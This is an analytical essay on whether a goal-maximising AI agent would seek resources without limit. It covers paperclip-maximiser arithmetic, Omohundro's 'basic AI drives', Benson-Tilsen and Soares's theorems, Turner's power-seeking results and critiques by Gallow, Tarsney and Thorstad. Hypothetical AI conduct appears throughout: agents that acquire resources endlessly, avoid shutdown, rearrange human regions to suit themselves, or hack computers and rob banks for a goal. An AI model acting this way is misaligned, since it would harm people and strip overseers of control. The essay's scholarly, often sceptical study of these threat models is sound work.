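# Unbounded maximisation and the argument that an agent should always acquire more resources

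## The argument for endless expansion, step by step

Unbounded maximisation is the pursuit of a goal that has no finishing line, by an agent that always takes the option it rates highest. Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that such an agent would have a reason to go on acquiring resources without end. Most of them had artificial intelligence in mind, since a machine could in principle have one simple goal and nothing else. The usual illustration is an agent that makes paperclips. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, defines it as an agent that scores the future by the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Given two actions, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more. (The examples below ignore how long a paperclip lasts.)

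Suppose the agent runs ten factories and considers an eleventh. The new factory would turn out 1,000 paperclips over its working life. Building it would use up steel that the existing factories could have bent into 200. This agent cares about nothing except paperclips, so those 200 are the whole cost, and the factory leaves it 800 ahead. It builds. Then it considers a twelfth, and the sum comes out the same. Set out in full, the argument runs:

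1. More paperclips are always better.
2. One more factory yields more paperclips.
3. The paperclips gained exceed the paperclips given up to build the factory.
4. All of this holds however many factories the agent already has.
5. So there is no number of factories at which the agent should stop.

The premises do imply that, however many factories the agent has, another is worth building. But they concern different things. The premise that more paperclips are always better describes the agent's preferences, and the premise that another factory yields more paperclips describes production. Whether that factory is worth the steel it uses depends on how scarce steel is. The strongest premise is that nothing changes with size. It is much easier to show that the eleventh factory is worth building than to show that the millionth is, when the nearby ore has run out.

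People often add that better methods strengthen the case for having more factories, because each factory yields more. In the example, a method that doubles a new factory's output to 2,000 raises the net gain from 800 to 1,800. If the old factories can use the method too, the steel would have made 400 paperclips in them, so the net gain is 1,600, which is still double the original. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), argues along these lines and describes two effects. Technology gives an agent more uses for matter and energy, which makes them worth more to it, and also makes them easier to get. The first effect raises *efficiency in use*, the output per unit of resource held, and the second raises *efficiency in acquisition*, the resources obtained per unit used up in getting them. The claim about efficiency in use depends on the premise that more paperclips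 are always better. An agent with an order for exactly 10,000 paperclips needs only five factories under the new method, instead of ten under the old one.

### The terms

Paperclips are this agent's *final goal*, which it wants for their own sake. Factories, steel and electricity are *instrumental goals*, which it wants because they help it make paperclips. If someone gave it a machine that made paperclips from seawater, it would no longer have a reason to want steel.

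A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. These numbers need not equal amounts of goods. Suppose two agents both always prefer more paperclips to fewer. The first scores an outcome by the number of paperclips in it, and the second by the square root of that number, so that 100 paperclips score 10, 400 score 20 and 900 score 30. The two agents make identical choices when every outcome is certain, but they can differ when outcomes are uncertain. Each then picks the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If they are offered either 400 paperclips for sure or a coin flip between 900 and none, the first agent flips the coin, because the flip has an expected utility of 450 and the sure option has 400. The second agent takes the 400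 paperclips, because by its scoring the flip has an expected utility of 15 and the sure option has 20.

Both are *maximisers*, meaning that each picks the option with the highest expected utility according to its own utility function. A maximiser need not be greedy, reckless or interested in quantity at all.

*Marginal value* is how much one more unit of a resource adds to expected utility. Suppose the eleventh factory has a one in ten chance of burning down before it makes anything. For the agent that counts each unit of output as one unit of utility, the factory's marginal value is then 900, which the agent compares with the cost of 200.

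The argument assumes that a capable agent would be a maximiser. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, bases this assumption on the expected utility theorem, a result in economics that goes back to John von Neumann. On Omohundro's reading, an agent that does not behave as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function can be exploited, meaning that it can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off by his own standards. This is a reason for an agent to have consistent preferences, but it does not determine what those preferences are about. An agent whose utility is highest when it owns exactly one shed can be perfectly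 consistent, and the theorem gives it no reason to build another.

### Where the argument comes from

In the oldest version of the argument, a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build computers for the search. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, is supposed to have suggested this, but the story has no firm date. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, take it from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, and the Alignment Forum wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes the idea as only "possibly" originating with Minsky. Minsky did publish a more general warning. In the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) warned about goal-achieving programs that make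 themselves more and more powerful, and thought that a slight accident of careless design would be enough for such machines to put their goals ahead of ours. That version doesn't mention a Riemann machine or make an argument about resources.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagines a well-meaning team of programmers who blunder in designing the goals of a superintelligence, a system that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Its top goal is to manufacture paperclips, so it starts to transform first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom describes this expansion in a single sentence and treats it as an obvious consequence of the goal. He is writing about the importance of choosing the right goal, and he does not consider what it would take to build each additional factory.

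Omohundro supplied the general argument a few years later in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. He claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include acquiring resources and using them efficiently. In the 2008 talk he lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and gives the example of a robot that wants only to win at chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) develops the example. The robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors, so it would have a motive to break into computers and rob banks. It would also want better search algorithms, because making an improvement uses resources once but the benefit lasts for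 the rest of the robot's existence. Omohundro therefore treats efficiency as an addition to acquiring resources, not a substitute for it. He also expects such systems to want resources early, so that they can use them for longer and keep others from taking them.

Bostrom's 2012 paper drops the word "drive", which he thinks misleadingly suggests a psychological tug. He points out that most people have good instrumental reasons to fill out a tax return, but nobody has a drive to do it. People mostly accumulate wealth far beyond their needs for social reasons such as status, but Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to infer that a superintelligence with no society around it would be content with a modest stock. He argues that, with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal, and that building and launching a single successful self-reproducing space probe could be enough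 to start the settlement of much of the observable universe. Even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use the surplus for better computation and stronger defences. Since further resources would keep getting easier to acquire, it might continue indefinitely despite steeply declining returns. He concludes that an extremely wide range of final goals would give such an agent the instrumental goal of unlimited resource acquisition.

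The conclusion that expansion is "unlimited" applies only to a *singleton*, an agent with no significant rivals, that can already reach resources and turn them into something useful with little effort. Even this agent would eventually have to stop expanding, because the accelerating expansion of the universe will carry the remaining matter out of reach.

### Never harmful, always helpful, always worth the cost

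Discussions of the argument often run together three claims about resources, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest claim is that more resources never hurt. An agent with eleven factories can do everything it could do with ten, because it can leave one idle. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who prove theorems about resource-seeking agents in a simple mathematical model, say that extra resources can increase an agent's freedom of action but cannot reduce it. This holds only if keeping idle resources has no downside, and in practice a warehouse needs guards and a large hoard may attract thieves. The agent must also have no objection to resources as such. LessWrong's wiki entry *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, which would have no reason to grow.

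The claim that more resources always help is stronger. If the local power station can run only ten factories, an eleventh adds no paperclips. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, extra resources have positive value as long as the best plan the agent could hope for includes some action that it can take only with those resources. An agent that has already done everything it wants done, and knows it, does not meet this condition. Omohundro also qualifies the claim. He writes that more resources "usually" allow better outcomes, and says in the talk that they help with "almost all" goals.

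The strongest claim, that acquiring more resources is always worthwhile, fails when acquiring them uses up more than they yield. For example, a factory built late in the expansion, on poor ground, might make 150 paperclips but use up enough steel for 200 during construction. The agent would gladly accept this factory as a gift, but it should not build it. Bostrom accepts the general point. He says that further investment may often not be worthwhile for agents that lack the technology to acquire resources without using up many others, or for agents that compete with others of similar power.

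Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that anyone who claims a powerful machine indifferent to humans would leave the Earth alone must show that the planet's resources are not worth the effort of taking them. They find this implausible because every square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. Their judgement seems right for a very capable agent, but it depends on the amounts involved and could be wrong for a weaker agent or a more barren planet.

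If an additional resource is worth what the agent gives up to get it, then it also helps the agent, and if it helps, it does no harm. But a harmless resource may not help, and a helpful one may not be worth what the agent gives up. The argument for endless expansion needs more resources to be worth acquiring however many the agent already has, while the agent's ability to leave its surplus idle supports only the claim that more resources do no harm. For example, the fact that an eleventh factory could do no harm is not a reason to build it.

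### Unbounded utility and unbounded acquisition

The phrase "unbounded maximiser" is ambiguous in another way. It may mean that the agent's utility has no upper limit or that the agent never stops acquiring resources, and either can be true without the other.

The agent that values every paperclip equally has no upper limit on its utility. Suppose every factory makes 1,000 paperclips, but each takes more resources to build than the last because the steel is harder to reach. The first factory uses up resources worth 150 paperclips, the second 300, the third 450, and so on. The sixth uses up 900 and is worth building. The seventh would use up 1,050, which is more than it would make, so the agent stops at six even though it would still prefer more paperclips to fewer.

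Now take an agent with *bounded utility*, which may keep rising towards a ceiling but never exceeds it. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and each factory closes half of the remaining gap, so the first brings the agent's utility to a half, the second to three quarters and the third to seven eighths. If factories have no downside, this agent never stops building them, because the next one always adds something. (Bostrom's agent that wants just 32 paperclips, and goes on acquiring resources to check its count, is a similar case.) But if the agent also dislikes factories a little and subtracts 0.01 for each, it stops at six as well, because the sixth adds about 0.016 and the seventh would add less than 0.008.

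### Diminishing returns and diminishing marginal utility

Production has *diminishing returns* when each extra unit of resource adds less output than the one before. For example, the first factory sits on the ore and makes 1,000 paperclips, the second has to haul its ore and makes 800, and the third makes 640. *Diminishing marginal utility* is instead a property of an agent's preferences, and means that each extra unit of output or resources adds less utility than the one before. The agent that scores by square roots gains 10 utility from its first 100 paperclips, then needs 300 more to gain another 10.

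Falling output limits how many factories an agent builds, but diminishing marginal utility does not always lower that number further. If each factory again uses up 200 paperclips to build and makes a fifth fewer than the one before, the eighth makes about 210 and the ninth about 168. An agent whose utility equals its number of paperclips therefore builds eight, because the ninth would use up more than it makes. An agent whose utility is the square root of that number also builds eight. It values each additional paperclip less, but it still prefers more to fewer, so when there is no uncertainty it picks the plan that ends with the most. Its diminishing marginal utility affects its choices only when the outcome is risky, as in the coin flip, or when building uses up something other than paperclips that it also cares about.

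## Why extra resources cannot hurt an ideal maximiser

If an agent gains new plans and loses none of the old ones, the best it can do cannot get worse. Suppose the paperclip agent has three possible plans for its ten factories, with expected utilities of 6,000, 8,000 and 9,500. It then gets an eleventh factory, which makes a fourth plan possible. The agent switches to the fourth plan if its expected utility is 11,000, but keeps its current best plan if the new one would yield only 7,000. In general, if set B contains every plan in set A, then the highest expected utility in B is at least as high as the highest in A, because the best plan in A is also in B.

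This holds whatever the agent wants, and whether or not its utility has a ceiling. But the proof only rules out a loss.

### What has to stay the same

The argument holds only if the agent gets the factory without giving up anything it already has. If the agent must use steel to build the factory, it can no longer carry out plans that needed that steel, so its new options don't include all of its old ones.

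Delay shortens the list of available plans in the same way. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to acquire more resources would delay the delivery. Choosing takes time too, and Gallow points out that it isn't irrational to prefer a short, curated list of options to a long one. An ideal maximiser compares all its plans instantly and without effort, so it has no use for a shorter list.

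Having more options than one's neighbours may also provoke their resentment and competition, which Gallow counts as a real drawback of having those options. He also describes a case in which free information makes an agent worse off. The agent picks whatever it would be most glad to learn it had picked, and it cannot commit itself in advance. A perfect predictor has already given it 100 paperclips if it foresaw that the agent would later hand one back. Before making that choice, the agent can either learn the prediction for free or give up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant. If it learns the prediction, it will gain nothing by handing over a paperclip, so it won't, and the predictor will have foreseen this and given it nothing. If it stays ignorant, it will hand one over, because doing so means the 100 are almost certainly there. The agent therefore gives up the 90 and ends up with 9 paperclips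 instead of none. It would have had 99 by learning the prediction and handing over the paperclip anyway, but although that plan was among its options, its later self would not have carried it out.

### A model with regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares build a model that makes such conditions explicit. Their universe consists of a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it commits to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may change the region's state and use up, return or produce resources. Technology also counts as a resource, since a machine can make new actions possible. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states of the regions, and it picks a plan that maximises this sum. Because only the final states matter,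 the agent is indifferent to how long it takes to reach them.

The theorems use four terms. A *null action* produces no new resources. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that always returns the resources the agent commits to it and at some point produces new ones. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, since they take energy to make and return it later. But their formal definition requires the agent to get its resources back at every step, so a solar panel fits only if making it and recovering the energy count as a single step. An agent is *indifferent* to a region if it places the same value on every state the region could end up in.

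**Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and some optimal plan leaves it with enough spare resources for a cheap lunch there. Then at least one optimal plan takes resources from that region. Adding the cheap lunch to the original plan returns all the borrowed resources and leaves the other regions unchanged. Since the agent doesn't care how this region ends up, the enlarged plan is also optimal. If the region offers a free lunch, the agent can add it to any plan.

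**Theorem 2.** The baseline is the best result the agent could get in all the other regions without taking anything from this one. If a cheap lunch in this region would supply the resources for a result strictly better than the baseline, then every optimal plan takes resources from this region, because a plan that takes nothing can at most equal the baseline.

Theorem 3 extends this result to an agent that cares slightly about the region, as measured by the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. If the gain elsewhere is larger than this difference, every optimal plan still takes resources from the region.

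### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world. Every region holds the same number of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, but it gives each region a weight, so a 1 counts double in a region with weight 2 and counts for nothing in a region with weight 0.

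In a small example, the agent's home and a nearby field have three bits each. Home has weight 1 and starts as 000, while the field has weight 0 and starts as 101. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves the field alone, it can burn one bit at home and use the energy to flip another, which gives a single 1 and a utility of 1. If it burns all three bits in the field, it can flip all three bits at home and reach a utility of 3. Burning takes no energy, so the field offers a free lunch, and Theorem 2 applies because using the field raises the agent's utility from 1 to 3.

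The result changes if the home starts in better order:

| Home at the start | Best utility without the field | Best utility with the field | Field bits that optimal plans burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 3 | all three |
| 110 | 2 | 3 | one, two or three |
| 111 | 3 | 3 | none, one, two or three |

When the home starts as 110, the agent needs one unit of energy. Theorem 2 still applies, but it guarantees only that the agent burns something, and one optimal plan leaves two bits of the field intact. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove that the agent burns all the bits in such a region, or all but one, if it has enough use for the energy. Specifically, they assume that the agent cares about every other region and that those regions together contain at least as many 0s as the field has bits.

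When the home starts as 111, the agent's goal is already fully met, and only Theorem 1 applies. Some optimal plans burn the field, since this does no harm, but doing nothing is also optimal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't specify which optimal plan their agent picks, so the model gives no reason to expect this agent to take the field. If burning a bit lowered the agent's utility even slightly, leaving the field alone would be the only optimal plan.

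A rich supply elsewhere can have the same effect. If the home that starts as 000 also has a quarry with three more bits that the agent doesn't care about, the agent can get all the energy it needs from the quarry and leave the field untouched. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that plentiful energy in space would not make a powerful machine leave the Earth alone, because it could take the Earth's energy as well. That is right if the machine can use more energy than space supplies, but if space supplies all it can use, Theorem 2 does not apply to the Earth.

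For Theorem 3, suppose there is no quarry and the field has a weight of 0.1. The field's three bits can then add at most 0.3 to the agent's utility. The agent can reach at most 1.3 without burning any of them, but still reaches 3 by burning them all, so it burns them. If the weight is 1.1 instead, the agent does better by burning two bits at home. It uses one unit of energy to turn the field into 111 and the other to flip the last bit at home, for a total utility of 4.3.

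The agent changes the field in both cases. Benson-Tilsen and Soares see this as a general danger for people who live in such a region, since an agent that cares about the region will rearrange it to suit its own values. They also expect the agent to trade with the inhabitants only as long as it gains more from trade than from force. But if the field had started as 111 with a weight of 1.1, the agent would have left it alone, because it already liked the field that way.

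### Agents with unknown goals

The theorems so far apply to an agent whose goal is given. A separate line of work asks what an agent would probably do if nobody knew its goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. They define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward that an agent could collect from there on if it acted optimally, where the average runs over many possible reward functions. In the notation that Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, uses,

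Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the total discounted reward from the best course of action starting in state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over reward functions. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent gets just for being in s, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

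Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options tend to have more power. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room in which it can settle in one of two states. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutting down gets the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four a patient agent enters the room. The general theorem compares two actions that lead to regions the agent could not reach otherwise. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates it, if one region contains a relabelled copy of the other, then moving into the larger region tends to be optimal, whatever the discount rate. "Tends to" means that at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards favour the larger region as favour the smaller one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises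 the guaranteed share of reassignments under which avoiding shutdown is optimal from a half to three quarters in one toy environment.

These results concern optimal behaviour, which Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defends as a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents". They are also about options, and an agent can have more options without having more of a material resource such as steel. Thorstad notes that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

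Gallow is more sceptical, partly because he lets the agent care about everything, including how an outcome comes about. In the Bit Universe, a burnt field and an intact one are equally good as long as the home is the same, but Gallow's agent might prefer either. An eleventh factory never simply adds options for such an agent, because owning eleven factories and leaving one idle is a different outcome from owning ten, and the agent might prefer owning ten.

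He then supposes that the agent's desires are random. He expects every possible world to satisfy them equally well on average, with the chances symmetric around that average, and he assumes that how well one world satisfies them is independent of how well any other does. In a one-off choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, so it is as likely to prefer leaving resources as acquiring them.

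Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is more likely to make some kinds of choice, such as those that leave less to chance and, in many simple cases, those that keep its desires as they are. It is also more likely to take actions that allow more choices later. Suppose the agent sees five prizes one after another and can take only one. The first has a one in five chance of being the one it wants most, so the agent passes it up with a probability of four in five. This tendency to keep choices open is not the same as a preference for safety or wealth, and Gallow finds no general preference for acquiring resources. In another of his examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. An agent that sticks to a plan chosen at the start is much more likely to play, because most of the available plans begin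 with playing.

He also points out that something useful may not be worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he values the time it would take more than the money.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a modest version of the claim that agents tend to seek power. The agent moves through a finite series of choices and chance events towards one of a finite number of outcomes. It has more power if it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries* (assignments of probabilities to the outcomes). Tarsney too considers an agent with random goals. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. When the agent is indifferent between two options, it picks at random.

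Tarsney proves that this agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers every lottery another position offers, plus others. Some possible agents would benefit from the extra lotteries, and the rest would be indifferent to them, like the agent whose home is already in order. The agent is almost certain to choose the larger set if it extends the smaller one in every direction, so that whatever the agent wanted, it could improve on any lottery in the smaller set. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's options in this way, but admits that the assumption "involves quite a bit of idealization".

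Gallow had complained that results of this kind are uninteresting. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is useful, but only in the way free birthday candles are useful. Tarsney answers that his result also implies that an agent should be willing to give something up for power. Suppose an agent's present position is worth 0.6 to it, a more powerful one would be worth 0.7, and a failed attempt to reach the better position would leave it with an outcome worth 0. The agent should try as long as the chance of failure is below one in seven, a risk few people would take for birthday candles.

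Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. In the first position, it can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome prefers the first position, because ruling out that outcome gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the second, where it can get that outcome with a probability of a half instead of a third. Predicting which position an agent will probably choose therefore requires knowing which kind of agent is more common.

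### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that a wide range of agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. His objections matter less for an agent that wants only paperclips. For example, he says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. The paperclip agent has no such competing goals.

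Thorstad replies to Benson-Tilsen and Soares that an agent which cares nothing for humanity would, unsurprisingly, treat it badly. He compares this to his own treatment of coffee beans, which he grinds every morning because he cares little for their welfare. When the agent does care about a region, the outcome depends on the weight it gives that region, and he thinks designers could simply give the human region a large weight. In the example above, raising the field's weight from 0.1 to 1.1 saved it from burning. The agent still rearranged the field to suit itself, and the inhabitants might have wanted something else. But this counts against Thorstad only if designers could not give the agent values close enough to those of the inhabitants, and he is right that the theorems don't establish that they couldn't.

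His objection to Turner and colleagues seems stronger to me. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Perhaps a sophisticated agent would notice that these states are much alike and value them similarly, but then the number of states was a poor guide to its behaviour. If the agent would go in, designers have an easy way to keep it harmless.

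The best reply avoids relabelled copies by using Tarsney's simplest result, which compares a set of lotteries with a larger set that contains them. An agent with the larger set can do at least as well whatever its goals are, so there is no need to count states or guess how its goals came about. Dreamland is not a counterexample, because an agent that enters it loses the outcomes it could have reached outside. But the result rarely applies exactly, since Tarsney concedes that most if not all real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others.

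### Whether any of this implies expansion without limit

None of these theorems shows that an agent would expand forever. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that everything in their model is finite, including the resources, so the agent eventually has none left to take. Theorem 2 doesn't even show that the agent takes them all, since an agent that needs one more bit can stop after burning one.

In Tarsney's framework, power has a maximum. An agent with *absolute power* can bring about any outcome with certainty, so another factory would not make it more powerful. Tarsney thinks his results are most informative about agents with a real chance of getting close to absolute power, and much less informative about agents with many rivals, for whom pursuing power is risky and closes off other options. Because he assumes a finite number of outcomes, utility also has a ceiling, so the gains from more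 power must eventually become small. The agent that would accept a one in seven chance of disaster to move from 0.6 to 0.7 would accept only about a one in seventy-one chance to move from 0.70 to 0.71.

Theorem 2 implies endless expansion only if it applies again after every acquisition. Each time, there must be another region with a cheap lunch, and its resources must make a strictly better outcome possible. An agent that values every paperclip equally can always use more steel, but whether it can keep finding cheap lunches depends on its environment. A mine that uses up more steel than it produces is not a cheap lunch, and none of the theorems gives the agent a reason to dig it.

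## Diminishing returns and the cost of one more factory

An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible should keep building factories until the next one would add no more than it costs. Because only the next factory's yield matters, an agent can own a hundred very productive factories and still have no reason to build another.

Suppose the agent values every tonne of paperclips equally, unlike an agent whose utility levels off, and knows exactly what each factory will do. Its choice then depends only on production and cost. With N factories it makes 100√N tonnes a year, and all of them run for T years. One factory makes 100 tonnes a year, but four make only 200 and a hundred make only 1,000, because they share the same ore and the same power station. Each factory uses up material worth 50 tonnes of paperclips, so the agent's total gain in tonnes is

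100T√N − 50N.

One more factory adds roughly 50T/√N tonnes over the whole period. When √N = T, this equals the 50 tonnes it takes to build the factory, so the best number of factories is T².

If T is ten years, the first factory adds 1,000 tonnes, the second 414 and the tenth 162. The 100th adds slightly more than the 50 tonnes each factory uses up, and the 101st adds slightly less, so the agent stops at 100. Those 100 factories make 10,000 tonnes and use up 5,000. The average factory still makes 100 tonnes, twice what it uses up, and an agent that went by the average might carry on to 400 factories. Those would make 20,000 tonnes and use up 20,000, so the agent would have gained nothing.

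| Years of production | Cost per factory | Best number of factories | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 tonnes | 100 | 5,000 tonnes |
| 100 | 50 tonnes | 10,000 | 500,000 tonnes |
| 10 | 5 tonnes | 10,000 | 50,000 tonnes |

Making the horizon ten times longer, or each factory ten times cheaper, multiplies the best number of factories by a hundred. The size of this increase depends on how fast returns diminish. If output rose with N to the power of 0.9 instead of with its square root, either change would multiply the best number by ten billion. An agent with those returns still has a best number of factories, but it may run out of steel long before reaching it.

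With constant returns, there is no best number of factories. If N factories make 100N tonnes a year, then each factory adds 1,000 tonnes over ten years and takes 50 to build, whether it is the first or the millionth, so the agent stops only when its materials run out. Diminishing returns therefore set a number at which to stop, and that number is higher when factories take less to build or the agent plans over a longer period.

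But diminishing returns in one place may not limit the agent overall. If a second valley has its own ore and power, the agent can build another 100 factories there and gain another 5,000 tonnes over ten years. It should do so if opening up the valley uses less than 5,000 tonnes. With an endless supply of such valleys, the agent would face constant returns again, because each valley would add as much as the last.

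### Discounting

So far a tonne of paperclips has been worth the same whenever the agent gets it. An agent that discounts at 5% a year values 105 tonnes next year the same as 100 tonnes now, and one tonne a year forever, starting next year, is worth 1/0.05 = 20 tonnes today. An endless horizon is therefore equivalent to a 20-year horizon without discounting, and the agent stops at 20 squared, or 400 factories. At 1% a year it would stop at 10,000. With no discounting, every factory would eventually make up for the paperclips given up to build it, however little it added each year, and the agent would have no reason to stop.

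Bostrom argues that discounting need not end an agent's expansion. He considers an agent that discounts at a constant rate and gathers resources by sending out self-reproducing space probes. Because the probes cannot travel faster than light, the agent's resources grow at most polynomially, which means no faster than some fixed power of time, such as its cube. Discounting shrinks the value of future resources exponentially, so resources gained in the distant future are worth almost nothing today. Bostrom argues that expansion could still be worthwhile at any later date, because the resources it uses up are discounted too. For example, a probe launched in 100 million years will use up resources that are themselves 100 million years away.

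Suppose a probe uses up enough material to make 50 tonnes of paperclips and, ten years later, reaches enough to make 1,000 tonnes. If the agent discounts future paperclips at 5% a year, those 1,000 tonnes are worth about 614 at launch, or about twelve times the 50 tonnes given up. The ratio is the same if the agent plans the launch for a century from now, because discounting divides both the 50 and the 614 by about 130.

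The same reasoning applies to factories, but there it favours stopping. The 401st factory is worth slightly less today than the resources needed to build it, and postponing it for a century shrinks both figures equally. The conclusions differ because the two cases assume different returns. Bostrom's later probes still bring in at least as much as they take to build because they go to places no earlier probe has used, while each new factory has to share the ore with all the others.

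Needing fewer resources for each expansion could make up for declining returns, as Bostrom suggests. In the factory example, though, the resources needed to build the next factory would have to fall at least as fast as its yield. That could not continue forever if every factory needed some minimum amount of steel, because the yield would eventually drop below that amount.

His argument about discounting also requires the probe to arrive soon enough after launch. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the 1,000 tonnes are worth less than the resources spent on the probe if the journey takes more than about 61 years. Journeys between galaxies would take millions of years. Launching the same probe on a one-million-year journey would be worthwhile only if the agent's discount rate were below about 0.0003% a year. An agent with an ordinary investor's discount rate might therefore spread to nearby stars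 but never leave the galaxy.

### Limits to management

Companies face a similar choice about when to stop growing. The economist Frank Knight thought the prospect of monopoly profits gave firms a powerful incentive to expand without limit, so some equally powerful force must make them less efficient as they grow. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) quotes Knight and tries to identify that force.

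Coase starts with why firms exist. Using a market has costs, since buyers have to find out prices and negotiate contracts. A manager who can direct employees avoids some of these costs, but organising work inside the firm has its own. He argues that a firm tends to grow until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as carrying it out on the open market or leaving it to another firm.

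Organising an extra transaction within a firm may become more expensive as the firm grows. A manager with more to oversee may also fail to put people and materials to their best use. Coase thought economists probably meant these two effects by "diminishing returns to management". A large firm may also have to pay more for its inputs. Some economists argued that capable people would rather run a small business than a department in a big one, which makes managers expensive for large firms to hire. Coase found it hard to say whether the price of inputs or the difficulty of management mattered more. He expected organising costs and mistakes to increase as a firm's activities became more varied and spread out, and as prices became more likely to change.

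Rising costs in one product do not by themselves limit a firm's growth, because the firm can start making another. Coase imagines industries arranged in rings around a town. A firm that expands along its own ring eventually finds it cheaper to start a different activity nearby than to extend the old one further. The paperclip agent does something similar when it leaves a crowded valley for a new one.

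An agent that can copy itself avoids some of these limits. It can put a copy in charge of every factory, and a copy whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to run its own business. The copies still need hardware and electricity, which the agent can count among the resources each factory requires. If running a copy uses up material equivalent to 10 tonnes, each factory takes 60 tonnes instead of 50, and the best number of factories over ten years falls from 100 to 69.

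But copies don't automatically know what the others are doing. If two of them count on the same ore, one will end up with an idle factory, so they have to exchange messages, which take longer to arrive as the agent spreads out. Coase expected the telephone and the telegraph to make firms larger by reducing the cost of managing at a distance, unless they reduced the cost of using markets even more. But no invention could make a message travel faster than light, so copying does less to overcome distance than any other limit on management.

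In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2022) calculates how many messages a distant colony and its home galaxy could exchange, each replying to the last, before the expansion of the universe cut them off. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, a few dozen galaxies that gravity holds together. The limit is about 2,770 messages for the nearest large galaxy outside this group, about six million light years away, and about 70 for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away.

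A head office could not run factories in this way, but the paperclip agent may not need one. A copy in another galaxy can apply the stopping rule to the ore there without competing with the copies at home. A more serious danger is that distant copies stop pursuing paperclips. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, warns that a spacefaring civilisation's values could drift so far that its original aims would fail. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, are more optimistic. They point out that if probes fly straight to distant galaxies instead of hopping from one to the next, there may be no more than two steps between the original civilisation and any colony. This leaves few chances for copying errors, but a colony's goals could still change during the billions of years after it is founded.

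### The speed of light and the expansion of the universe

Ignoring the expansion of space, an agent that has been spreading for t years can hold at most the resources in a sphere with a radius of t light years. The volume of that sphere grows with the cube of t. Between the thousandth and the two-thousandth year it grows eightfold, whereas a stock that doubled every century would grow about a thousandfold. Factories that build factories might grow exponentially for a while, but they could not do so indefinitely.

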